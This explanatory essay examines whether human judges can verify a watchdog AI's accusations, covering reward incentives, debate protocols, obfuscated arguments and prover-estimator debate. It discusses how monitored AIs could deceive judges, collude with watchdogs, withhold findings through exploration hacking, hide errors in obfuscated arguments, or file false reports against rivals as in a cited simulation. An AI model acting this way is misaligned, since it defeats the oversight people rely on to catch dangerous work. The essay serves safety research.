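# Can human judges verify a watchdog AI's accusations of dangerous behaviour?

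## What a watchdog AI is and what its human judges must decide

A watchdog AI inspects the behaviour of another AI system and reports danger. The idea comes from scalable oversight, the part of AI safety research concerned with supervising AI systems when human time and expertise are scarce. AI agents write software, operate computers and work through long tasks on their own, producing far more material than people could read. A watchdog can read all of it, and people then look only at the cases it reports.

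Each report is an accusation, which claims that a particular act or output is dangerous and includes the watchdog's evidence. The actor is the AI being inspected. The judge is the person who decides whether the accusation is true, and upholds it by ruling that it is. The ruling also rewards or penalises both AIs, which shapes how they behave afterwards. A wrong ruling therefore trains both AIs on the error, in addition to letting a danger through or condemning harmless work.

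### One round, step by step

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to speed up its payment system. The agent makes forty changes to the code, and one of them removes a check that stops the system from charging a customer twice. The watchdog reads the transcript, which is the record of what the agent saw, wrote and did. If the watchdog stays silent, the change goes live and, in the simplest version of the scheme, nobody looks at it. If the watchdog accuses the agent, it names the change, shows the deleted lines and states that customers may now be charged twice.

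A judge, perhaps an engineer with fifteen minutes to spare, reads the accusation and must decide whether the agent did what it was accused of and whether that was dangerous. For example, deleting a check may not be dangerous if another part of the system does the same work.

Developers then turn the ruling into a score for each AI and use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. If the judge upholds the accusation, the watchdog gains reward and the actor loses it. If the judge rejects the accusation, the watchdog loses reward, and the actor keeps its reward or receives an extra one. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) model such a pair of AIs in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. They say a model has an "incentive" toward a behaviour when the training signal makes that behaviour more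 probable, which doesn't require the model to want anything.

The scores depend on the judge's rulings, so ground truth (the correct answer, knowable independently of the judge) affects training only to the extent that those rulings match it.

### Two published versions

Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, described one version of a watchdog AI, which he called "AI checks and balances". He worried that AI systems could become good at choosing actions whose problems people fail to catch. He suggested having some AIs critique others and carry out randomised audits of their behaviour, with the auditors trained on a different signal from the AIs they audit. Training might reward the audited AI for any answer that people rate highly, and the auditor for a compelling argument that a highly rated answer is misleading.

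His simplest example concerns security flaws in software. A system with its own aims might find a flaw and not report it until the flaw became useful. A system rewarded only for finding and patching flaws has much less to gain from staying quiet, and even less if it competes with several others that might report the flaw first.

Karnofsky then asked how people are to know which of the two AIs is deceiving them. He used an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, who also writes about AI risk. An eight-year-old has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, and some of the candidates are manipulative. Suppose the child asks adult A to look for signs that adult B is lying. A reports that B is lying, and B denies it. Karnofsky called it "genuinely uncertain" whether the child could work out the truth, and thought it would depend on the details. In the hopeful version of the story,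 the child needs only to verify basic factual claims to see who the best candidate is. The usefulness of a watchdog AI therefore depends heavily on whether people can settle disputes between AIs by checking claims that simple. Karnofsky also said the arrangement could fail if the AIs coordinate against the people they report to.

A first-time contributor to the forum LessWrong specified the rewards more explicitly in *A Proposal for AI Alignment* (2023). Its four roles include an "agent", which acts, and a "police" model, which is the watchdog. The police model receives the agent's inputs and outputs before anyone uses them, and it earns reward when it gets the agent punished. On its own, it would learn to get the agent punished continuously, making the agent useless. The proposal therefore adds a "defendant" model that earns reward when the agent is rewarded for acceptable behaviour.

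When the police and defendant give the same answer, the system accepts it. When they disagree, the judge decides. A ruling that the agent behaved badly penalises the agent and the defendant and rewards the police, and a ruling that it behaved well does the reverse. The system withholds any output it classes as bad, so no user sees it and no computer runs it. Under the proposal, the police, defendant and judge continue their roles after training ends.

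Early in training, the judge is an AI model that has learned from labelled examples to recognise bad responses. A human takes over once the police and defendant disagree less often, so there are fewer disputes to settle. A person who can settle these disputes could also grade the agent directly, but would then have to read every response instead of only the disputed ones.

*A Proposal for AI Alignment* explicitly assumes a human judge who is smart enough to understand when and why an output is bad, and concedes that this might stop being true as models improve. It proposes that the police and defendant each give a justification, which should make the dispute easier to follow. But it adds that more capable models might use those justifications to manipulate the judge, in which case the system would fail. It then suggests another layer, with separate police and defendants for the original police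 and defendant. This seems only to move the problem, since somebody still has to rule on the last dispute.

The proposal also leaves a gap when police and defendant agree but are both wrong, because no human sees the case. A protocol by Agarwal and colleagues closes part of this gap. It sends the judge, who may be a human, every answer the watchdog flags and a random share of those it doesn't. The random draw happens after the answer and the flag are fixed, and neither AI can see it. If the judge finds an error in an unflagged answer, the ruling can penalize both the actor that gave the answer and the watchdog that failed to flag it.

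Debate is closely related to these schemes. In a debate, two AIs argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies debate as a way for a weaker judge to decide which of a stronger model's answers deserve reward.

### How the judges' error rates shape the watchdog

Two numbers describe how well judges do this job. The true-uphold rate, s, is the share of true accusations that they uphold, and the false-uphold rate, f, is the share of false accusations that they uphold. Perfect judges would have s = 1 and f = 0, while judges who toss a coin have s = f = 0.5. Judges who uphold everything have s = 1 but also f = 1, so a high true-uphold rate is not evidence of good judging unless the false-uphold rate is also known.

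A small model shows what these rates do to a watchdog in training. Say that the watchdog earns 1 when the judge upholds its accusation, loses c when the judge rejects it, and gets nothing for silence. Let p be its estimate of the probability that the behaviour in front of it is dangerous. The chance that the judge upholds an accusation is then

p·s + (1 − p)·f

because the accusation is true with probability p and false otherwise. Call this chance q. Accusing yields q − c·(1 − q) on average, which is better than the zero for silence whenever

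p·s + (1 − p)·f > c/(1 + c)

If the judges are at all informative (s greater than f), the watchdog gains by accusing once p passes (c/(1 + c) − f)/(s − f). With c = 1, so that a rejection costs as much as a success earns, the right-hand side of the inequality is one half, and the watchdog should accuse when the judge is more likely than not to agree. For s = 0.9 and f = 0.2 the threshold is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Other judges give quite different watchdogs:

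| True-uphold rate s | False-uphold rate f | With c = 1, accusing pays when |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | p is above 0.43 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | p is above 0.75 |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | never, even at p = 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | always, even at p = 0 |

At s = 0.45, a watchdog that is certain of the danger still loses 0.10 on average by reporting it, because the judge rejects 55% of true accusations. Training then pushes it toward never reporting anything. At f = 0.55, the watchdog earns 0.10 on average even for an accusation it is certain is false. Training then gives it no incentive to distinguish danger from safety, even though these judges recognise 90% of true accusations, as many as the judges in the top row do.

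A designer can repair some of this by changing the penalty c. For the judges with s = 0.45 and f = 0.2, lowering c from 1 to 0.5 makes the watchdog accuse again when p is above 0.53. For those with s = 0.9 and f = 0.55, raising c from 1 to 3 makes the watchdog selective again, with a threshold of 0.57. But the designer needs to know s and f to choose the penalty, and can measure them only on cases where the ground truth is available. When s equals f, no penalty helps, because an accusation has the same chance of success whatever the watchdog has found.

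Randomly checking the cases the watchdog passed over also helps. Suppose the judge examines one in ten of these cases, and the watchdog loses 5 whenever the judge rules one dangerous, rightly or wrongly. If those rulings follow the same s and f, the watchdog loses 0.5·q on average by staying silent. With c = 1, an accusation yields 2q − 1, so accusing is better than silence when q is above 0.4. Without the checks, q had to be above 0.5. For s = 0.45 and f = 0.2, the watchdog now accuses when p is above 0.8. This threshold is optimistic because it assumes that judges spot a danger equally often when no accusation points them to it.

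The rates in the table are invented for illustration, and a real watchdog doesn't do this calculation. Training shifts it toward whatever has scored well. For real judges, s and f also vary between kinds of accusation. Judges may uphold nearly every true accusation about deleted backups but fewer than half of those about a flaw spread across thirty files. A watchdog trained on their verdicts would then learn to report the deleted backups and not the scattered flaw, even if the flaw is worse. The wording of an accusation may also change both rates, and training rewards whatever wording judges accept.

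Agarwal and colleagues give a more general version of the calculation, which uses the same two error rates for the judge and adds a cost for each audit. If that cost is zero, their condition for auditing reduces to the inequality above.

*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) provides some experimental evidence of what happens when accusations always succeed. The researchers simulated groups of competing AI agents that could report rivals for breaking rules. Any report immediately removed its target, which amounts to s = f = 1. Half the agents in each group were bad actors. Some of these had been trained on unrelated harmful material, such as bad advice and insecure code, but not to misuse reports. In simulations of social media marketing and competing chatbot services, these models still filed false reports against competitors, and the mechanism removed well-behaved agents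 nearly as fast as bad ones.

In a fishing simulation, the same models reported mostly real violations. Overfishing by others shrank the stock they all depended on, so accurate reports served their interests. These agents are only loosely comparable to a watchdog. They gained from a rival's removal but were not rewarded for each successful report, and a language model, not a human judge, decided which reports counted as false. The result still fits the table's last row. Ye and Steinhardt got more robust results by tracking each agent's reliability over time and raising the penalty for repeated false reports, but this requires some way to tell that a report was false.

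### What the actor learns from a rejected accusation

If the deleted check in the payment system was essential but the engineer rejects the accusation, the actor keeps its reward for a set of changes that included a dangerous one, and training makes similar dangerous changes more likely. The wrong ruling does wider damage under the rules of *A Proposal for AI Alignment*, which reward the agent for the dangerous act, reward the defendant for defending it and penalise the police model for making a correct accusation.

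How much this weakens the pressure on the actor depends on the gap between s and f. Suppose that the judge reviews every act and that the actor receives a penalty L whenever the ruling is "dangerous". A dangerous act is penalised with probability s and a harmless one with probability f, so choosing the harmless act lowers the actor's expected penalty by (s − f)·L. If the dangerous act has some advantage, such as finishing the task faster, the penalty deters it only when (s − f)·L is larger than that advantage. With f = 0.2, L must be more than about 1.4 times the advantage at s = 0.9, 2.5 times at s = 0.6 and 4 times at s = 0.45. The deterrence formula in Agarwal and colleagues also centres on the difference between these two rates.

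Raising the penalty helps only while the watchdog keeps making accusations. In the table's case of s = 0.45, it has stopped making them, so a penalty of any size deters nothing. Large penalties also fall on harmless work. With f = 0.55 and a watchdog that accuses every time, the actor is penalised for more than half of its harmless acts and may learn to refuse tasks or do as little as possible.

Judges tend to miss particular kinds of danger, so their errors also train the actor towards those kinds. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) made the general point that models that learn from people's ratings can exploit the difference between what is good and what people evaluate positively. Karnofsky had the same concern about audits, which might unintentionally train the audited systems to deceive human auditors. He hoped that AI auditors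 would make this harder, because the actor would have to deceive something like a copy of itself. That might improve detection, but if the watchdog catches the act and the human judge rejects the accusation, the actor escapes without having deceived the watchdog.

Reliable verdicts would remove this problem, but they would not be enough to make the training succeed. Agarwal and colleagues trained one small language model to write code or abstain and another to expose its bugs, using software tests instead of a human judge. Under fixed rewards, the share of wrong solutions among all the coder's responses stayed at about 60%. When a controller adjusted the rewards throughout training, that share fell from 62% to 29%. On a separate set of 400 problems, the coder trained with adjusted rewards again gave the fewest wrong solutions, but it abstained so often that it solved fewer problems than a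 model trained with a simple fixed reward. The researchers ran each variant only once, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

### Where opinions divide

The rates s and f are properties of the human judges, and there are three views on what they are when the actor is a capable AI. The first is that people can judge accusations reliably, because a danger that takes weeks to find may take minutes to check once somebody has pointed it out. The second is that they cannot, because a judge who does not understand the actor's work cannot tell a true accusation from an equally convincing false one. The third is that whether they can depends on what evidence they can check for themselves and how much time and help they have.

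## The case that a danger, once pointed out, is easy to check

Optimists about human judges argue that checking a danger is easier than finding one. Suppose an actor writes a program of 200,000 lines, and one of them sends every customer's password to an outside server. At ten seconds a line, a reviewer would need about fourteen 40-hour weeks to read the program and might still miss that line. The watchdog can read all of it and name the file, the line and the server's address. The judge then needs only a few minutes to open the file, confirm that the line is there and look up who owns the server.

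The same check exposes a false accusation just as quickly, because the judge finds that the line doesn't exist or that the server belongs to the company's own login service. Optimists therefore expect both a high true-uphold rate and a low false-uphold rate, since the judge is checking a fact rather than deciding which AI sounds more convincing. In the hopeful version of the Cold Takes analogy, the child likewise needs only to verify basic facts.

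Many tasks are easier to check than to do. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of sudoku, where solving a puzzle means trying many candidates but checking a completed grid is trivial. He also notes that a team may need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, while anyone can quickly see whether the site works. Sudoku is the better comparison for a watchdog, because a site that works can still leak passwords.

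### From one piece of evidence to a debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, gave the argument a mathematical form borrowed from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. Their model replaces the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. H represents a judge who can do only fairly short checks but does them without error.

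Working alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. The class NP is larger, as far as anyone knows. It contains the questions for which every "yes" has a piece of evidence that H can check. If q is the question and x the evidence, the answer is yes when

there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1

An accusation with decisive evidence has this form. In the password example, q is the program and x is the harmful line. A person could read all 200,000 lines, slowly, but could never finish some other searches. If a program fails on only one 100-bit input, a person might have to try up to 2^100 inputs to find it. If a watchdog finds that input, it can give it to the judge, who runs the program once and sees it fail.

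The actor can often reply to an accusation. It may admit deleting the check that prevents double charging, but claim that another part of the payment system also prevents it. The watchdog then needs an accusation x that H accepts whatever the actor replies, meaning H(q, x, y) = 1 for every possible reply y. The reply may also have a flaw, which the watchdog can point out, and so on. This exchange is a debate, and each further round lets H settle more questions.

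Irving and colleagues proved that if the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge H for whom optimal debate gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew that a chain of "there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a move…" can express any problem in the class.

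Their example of counting prime numbers shows how this works. The judge can add, and can test whether a single number is prime, but can't count all the primes in a large range. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 19 primes below 64, when there are 18. She must split the range in half and give a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to 19. At least one count is therefore wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points it out.

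| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–63 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 32–63 |
| 32–63 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 48–63 |
| 48–63 | 4 | 1 and 3 | 56–63 |
| 56–63 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 60–63 |
| 60–63 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 62–63 |
| 62–63 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 63 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 63 is prime. The judge sees that 63 is 7 × 9, so Alice loses. If she had said 18 at the start and given true counts throughout, Bob could not have successfully disputed any of them. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about the first billion numbers takes about 30 rounds.

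*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about software that narrows in the same way. A coding AI, the actor, submits a large set of changes. A reviewing AI, the watchdog, claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The actor defends the value by tracing the function step by step. The watchdog disputes one step, a call to a software library, saying the library doesn't behave as the actor claims. The actor cites the library's documentation, and the watchdog answers that the company's live system runs a different version from the one documented. The judge looks up the version number and rules without having read the changes.

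People make mistakes even on simple steps. Someone who gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, will get through 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time. In a debate, the two AIs have the job of finding the step that decides the dispute, and the person checks only that step.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how little a judge needs to read. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step in a computation, and the other, Bob, points to a step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that step and the two values that went into it. For a computation of m steps, that is at most log₂(m) + 3 bits, or about 43 bits for a trillion steps. This closely resembles a watchdog naming one line of a transcript. But the bound assumes debaters with unlimited computing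 power, and the paper leaves open whether judges could read as little in debates between real language models.

The 2018 paper included one small experiment, with an image classifier as the judge. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of digits. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest side won 88.9% of the time if the dishonest side had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% if it could change its answer. The result supports the idea that opponents can select revealing evidence for a weak judge, though it is not evidence about human judges. It also suggests that a watchdog should have to commit to a specific accusation before the dispute begins.

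### What the result assumes

Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies. Whether debate works in practice rests on an empirical claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and on several conditions:

- The judge must get the last step right. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a blog post about the paper, adds that people may not be smart enough to judge even the simplest facts in dispute.
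- The evidence must be genuine. Nobody can usefully debate a coin flip if the coin stays hidden, and a judge who checks a line in a transcript needs the transcript to be accurate.
- The two AIs must be about equally strong and play close to their best. A much stronger actor could make false claims that the watchdog cannot refute.
- One side must lose when the other wins. If both gain from a wrong verdict, neither has an incentive to expose it.
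- The honest side must be able to afford its arguments. The 2018 theorem sets no limit on computation.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) relaxed the last condition. In its protocols, an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people could judge, which for software means explaining every piece of the code. Shorter debates are still vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, in which neither side can locate the flaw.

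A judge who lacks expertise may still be able to check a specific accusation. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. One AI claims that a particular lemma contains the first mistake. The word "first" commits it to accepting everything before that lemma, so it can't switch to another objection if this one fails. The debate can then narrow to a single inference, which the judge may be able to check by its logical form without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about this, and said that only experiments could show whether people are good at judging such debates.

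### Leike's argument from ordinary evaluation

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued more broadly that evaluating work is easier than producing it. He mentioned the complexity class NP but relied mostly on everyday cases. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Employers can assess their staff in a small fraction of the time the staff spend working. He contrasted these cases with nutritional supplements, which buyers cannot test without laboratory equipment and many of which don't do what their makers claim.

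His example with the most numbers is NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that its reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. Yet separate review committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. This is weaker support than it sounds, because two committees can agree and both be wrong, and two that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time.

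Leike also gave exceptions. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a given file is an encrypted picture of a dog. Flaws planted by an adversary may be much harder to spot than accidental ones. Reviewers can't safely run code they suspect is harmful, and he thought rewriting it from scratch might then be easier than finding a hidden flaw. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) goes further and argues that even for ordinary code, reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more focused effort than writing it, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the author's logic before judging it.

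These exceptions mostly concern people who must search a whole piece of work for unknown flaws. A judge ruling on an accusation starts from a named flaw and may need to understand only the code around it, so the case for watchdogs could hold even where Leike's general principle fails. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI judges that score answers without a correct answer for comparison. It concludes that larger or more varied judges do not restore trustworthy supervision where verifying an answer is harder than finding a plausible one. It treats debate as a separate remedy, since a second AI can expose the error.

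### Who finds the danger

A short check is useful only if the watchdog finds the danger and reports it. Karnofsky's idea of a watchdog that resembles the actor helps here. The watchdog needs the abilities that the actor has and people lack, because these reveal opportunities for deception that people would miss, but it doesn't need to be superhuman in other ways.

Resemblance between the two AIs may also make them more likely to collude against the judge. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler argues that developers can prevent this, and that people can get trustworthy answers from a group of AIs without trusting any one of them. He says collusion is easier when there are few participants, when they have similar histories and goals, when they communicate freely, and when they deal with each other repeatedly and can observe what the others do. It is also easier when it can succeed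 without including everyone. Developers can make collusion harder by using many different systems, restricting communication between them, and having each make one-off decisions with no memory of earlier ones. They can also use several critics, any one of which could expose a deception.

Several watchdogs catch more dangers than one only if they don't all miss the same ones. If five watchdogs each have a 60% chance of reporting a certain danger, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one reports it is 99%. If the five are identical copies that miss the same things, the chance stays at 60%. Karnofsky likewise wanted developers to vary the abilities and incentives of the AIs that check one another. A designer could act on both arguments by using one watchdog that closely resembles the actor and several that don't.

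Drexler's argument addresses whether some AI will report the truth, but not whether people will recognise it. If five watchdogs each accuse harmless work 5% of the time and their errors are independent, at least one will make a false accusation in 23% of harmless cases. The judge has to reject these false accusations but uphold a true one that only one watchdog makes.

### When no single line is decisive

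Unlike a flaw in a proof, many dangers can't be confirmed by pointing to a single line of the transcript. An agent might read a staff directory, ask for wider access and copy a configuration file, each for a plausible reason, and the danger may lie only in the combination. The judge would then have to weigh several pieces of weak evidence.

Irving and colleagues anticipated this and suggested that a debater summarise the evidence and state its confidence in each point. The opponent can then attack any overstated point, which narrows the dispute as before. They thought this would work when the pieces of evidence combine by a simple operation such as addition, but were unsure whether it would work in general.

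Leike's answer was to treat missing evidence as a fault in itself. Suppose an actor's code works only if a certain large number is prime, and the actor offers no evidence that it is. The watchdog may be unable to show that the number isn't prime, but it can point out that the evidence is missing, which a judge can easily confirm. People then discard the code, whether the actor was right or was trying to slip in a bug. Leike accepted that people would lose some good work and might have to use a slower program.

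The prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues puts a similar burden of proof on the actor. The actor breaks the claim that its code is correct into smaller claims, and the watchdog assigns each a probability. To win, the actor must show that one of these probabilities is wrong in a particular direction. If the code has a flaw that neither AI can find, the watchdog can give low probabilities and the actor has no reliable way to show that they are wrong. The guarantee for honest actors covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions still hold when the probabilities change slightly. The protocol rejects correct work that rests on an unstable argument. Three of the authors found and corrected an error in the definition of stability used in an earlier version of the main theorem.

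*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) proposes that judges report low confidence when a debate hasn't helped them or, in the worst case, decide only when one side has given positive proof. If judges upheld only proven accusations, they would uphold few false ones, but they would also reject true accusations that rest on scattered evidence, and training would discourage the watchdog from making such accusations.

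### When the watchdog stays silent

A harmful line proves that a program is dangerous, but a watchdog's failure to report one doesn't prove that the program is safe. The complexity class NP has the same asymmetry. Every "yes" answer has evidence that a judge can check, but nobody knows of equally checkable evidence for every "no" answer.

Under optimal play, debate removes this difficulty. A perfect watchdog that earned reward for every danger it could demonstrate would stay silent only when there were none. Real watchdogs can miss dangers, and training might also produce one that withholds what it finds. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) treats such withholding as a central problem. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, and this one needs assurance against exploration hacking, where a model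 avoids strategies that would earn high reward, so that training never reinforces them. For instance, a debater might never use a good counterargument.

Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to provide that assurance. One of their ideas is to freeze one debater and continue training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably already playing near its best. They say nobody can yet make a strong safety argument from their sketch, but they are hopeful that better techniques will change this.

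Leike measured the problem by comparing the flaws that a model could detect when trained to recognise them with the flaws that it pointed out in written critiques. A large gap would have meant that the model was leaving out much of what it could detect. The gap he reported in 2022 was smaller than he had expected, but it didn't shrink as models got larger. He also suggested making AI outputs deliberately better or worse to test how well people evaluate them. Developers could plant flaws in the same way to measure how often a watchdog fails to report them, though only for the kinds of flaw that somebody has thought to plant.

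## The case that judges cannot tell true accusations from false ones

Sceptics accept that a judge can confirm that a line of code sends passwords to an outside server, but they doubt that the most important disputes can be settled by evidence that easy to check. The judge may not understand the subject, the error may be impossible to locate, or the watchdog may report nothing. Some also object to relying on a second powerful AI at all.

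### When the judge does not understand the subject

Suppose an actor is preparing the data for training a new AI model and drops 2% of the examples. The watchdog claims that the missing examples would have taught the new model to admit its mistakes. The actor replies that they only reworded other examples. A judge can confirm that the examples are gone, but it is a research question whether the new model will behave worse without them, and the judge may have to decide based only on which AI explains itself better.

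Karnofsky doubted that an eight-year-old could settle a dispute between two adults, and the same doubt applies to people judging a watchdog AI's accusations. In Cold Takes, he also imagined later systems that reason with concepts people couldn't understand after centuries of effort, or that know exactly which words will make a person do what they want. Eliezer Yudkowsky went further in *AGI Ruin* (2022), arguing that people cannot make a much more capable AI safe by checking its outputs, because they cannot work out what those outputs will lead to.

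Training can make the problem worse. Suppose that when judges can check an accusation, they uphold 95% of true ones and 5% of false ones. When they can't, they go by how convincing it sounds and uphold 60%, whether true or false. If judges can check half of the true accusations and half of the false ones, they uphold 77.5% of true accusations overall (s = 0.775) and 32.5% of false ones (f = 0.325), which looks usable. But a watchdog can learn which subjects the judges can't check. If it gets a reward of 1 for each accusation upheld and a penalty of 1 for each rejected, it gains 0.20 on average from every accusation on those subjects, including the false ones. If the judges upheld only 40% of these accusations, it would lose 0.20 on average, and training would push it towards silence on the subjects people understand least.

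Better rules can block some of the tactics that make false answers convincing. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes debates about physics problems, with people as debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers, made claims that were each correct but misleading together, and used ambiguous words, settling on a meaning later. The researchers then made debaters state separate claims and argue about one at a time. Debaters could also dispute whether the claims together supported the answer. Online workers had judged poorly at first, so the researchers began accepting only judges who correctly answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test.

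Another of their rules, cross-examination, deals with ambiguity. Suppose the actor says early on that its payment code "handles" duplicate charges. Later, when the watchdog shows that customers can be charged twice, the actor says it meant that they get a refund within a month. Under this rule, developers save a copy of the actor when it makes the first statement. The watchdog can later ask that copy what "handles" means, and the copy doesn't know which answer would help the actor. If the copy says "prevents", the watchdog can show the judge the contradiction.

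These rules hold each AI to a definite meaning, but they don't give the judge any missing knowledge. The dispute still has to narrow to something the judge understands, and Barnes and Christiano doubted that it always can. Long experience may justify an expert in being 90% confident of an answer, even if the expert can't give an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Similarly, a watchdog that has learned to recognise a dangerous pattern from thousands of transcripts could make a true accusation but have few reasons to offer the judge for believing it.

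### An error that nobody can locate

Even when the judge can understand every step of an argument, somebody has to find the wrong one. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In these obfuscated arguments, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

A small example shows how this is possible. An actor has to defend a false claim F, "this change to the payment code is safe". It picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false and that neither AI can settle, such as "the bank's server discards repeated requests". It then makes two claims:

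1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Claims 1 and 2 together prove F. F is false, so exactly one of them is wrong. Claim 1 is wrong if the server doesn't discard repeated requests, and claim 2 is wrong if it does. In the first case, claim 2 counts as true because an "if" statement in formal logic is true whenever its first half is false. Even given that F is false, the watchdog can't identify which claim to reject.

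The actor can split both claims again with two more undecided statements, B and C. Writing "⇒" for "if … then", it replaces claim 1 with "B ⇒ A" and "(B ⇒ A) ⇒ A", and splits claim 2 in the same way using C. Exactly one of the resulting four claims is false:

| The facts | The only false claim |
|---|---|
| A false, B true | B ⇒ A |
| A false, B false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| A true, C true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
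| A true, C false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

If A, B and C are as unpredictable as separate coin tosses, each claim has a 25% chance of being the false one. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 claims, one of which is false. A judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it.

The judge could require the watchdog to name the wrong step, but then a watchdog that can't name it loses even though its accusation is true. If the judge instead upholds accusations that don't name a step, a dishonest watchdog could defeat a correct argument of 1,024 steps by insisting that it contains an error somewhere. Spot checks hardly help, because every step in the correct argument is right, and so is nearly every step in the obfuscated one. For disputes of this kind, s and f are almost equal, and no choice of penalty can make the watchdog's training work.

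Sometimes a judge can still tell the two apart. Barnes and Christiano discuss RSA-2048, a very large number that mathematicians know to be composite but have not factored. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. An honest debater can use a standard test to prove that factors exist, but can't reliably say which of the two claims is false without factoring the number. But the honest debater may be able to convince the judge that any mistake in the test's proof would be fairly easy to find. The opponent's failure to find one then counts as evidence for the proof, whereas failing to find a factor is very weak evidence that none exists.

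In the physics debates, honest and dishonest arguments looked much more alike. Barnes and Christiano thought obfuscated arguments were possible for all the physics questions they had studied. Honest arguments were also long. The researchers had written out less than half of two of them, and each already contained about 30 claims. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a small claim to favour the honest side. But the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the hidden errors. Their result is good evidence that skilled people can construct such arguments, but weaker evidence about how often AI systems would do so in training.

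*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why it is often impractical for the actor to avoid the problem by writing out its whole argument for people to check. The version that people can judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the version another AI can judge is short. If the length of the human version were the cube of the AI version's, an argument that takes 1,000 steps for an AI would take a billion for a person.

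### Asking the watchdog for probabilities

Barnes and Christiano had no solution in 2020. The prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues offers a partial one, in which the watchdog no longer has to find the error. It works as follows:

1. The actor claims that its work is safe. The watchdog estimates the probability that this is true, and the actor earns a small starting reward to the extent that the estimate agrees with its claim.
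2. The actor says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits its claim into a few smaller ones.
3. The watchdog gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. If these probabilities imply a different estimate for the larger claim, and the actor named the direction correctly, the actor gains reward. If it named the wrong direction, it loses reward.
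5. The actor chooses one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats until the claim is simple enough for a person to judge. The last reward depends on how far the watchdog's estimate was from the person's ruling.

The watchdog loses whatever the actor gains. The possible rewards grow from round to round, so the human ruling carries the most weight.

The four claims in the table show why this helps. The watchdog can tell that the change is unsafe, so it gives the actor's main claim a probability of 0%. It can't tell where the error is, so it estimates that exactly one of the four smaller claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim therefore has a 75% chance of being true, while the chance that all four are true is 0%, which matches the first estimate. The actor picks one claim and challenges the 75% as too low. It can't tell where the error is either,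 so it gains 0.25 the three times in four that the claim is true and loses 0.75 the one time in four that it is false, for an average gain of zero.

If the change were safe and all four claims were true, the actor would gain 0.25 every time against the same estimates. The rewards differ between the honest actor and the dishonest one, even though nobody has located an error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under this protocol, an honest actor that knows the answers to all its smaller claims and has a stable argument can earn a positive average reward against any watchdog, however powerful. They also proved that, for any strategy a dishonest actor uses, a watchdog using comparable computation can keep the actor's average reward from wrong claims close to zero. This second result doesn't require a stable argument, so instability doesn't let a dishonest actor win with false claims.

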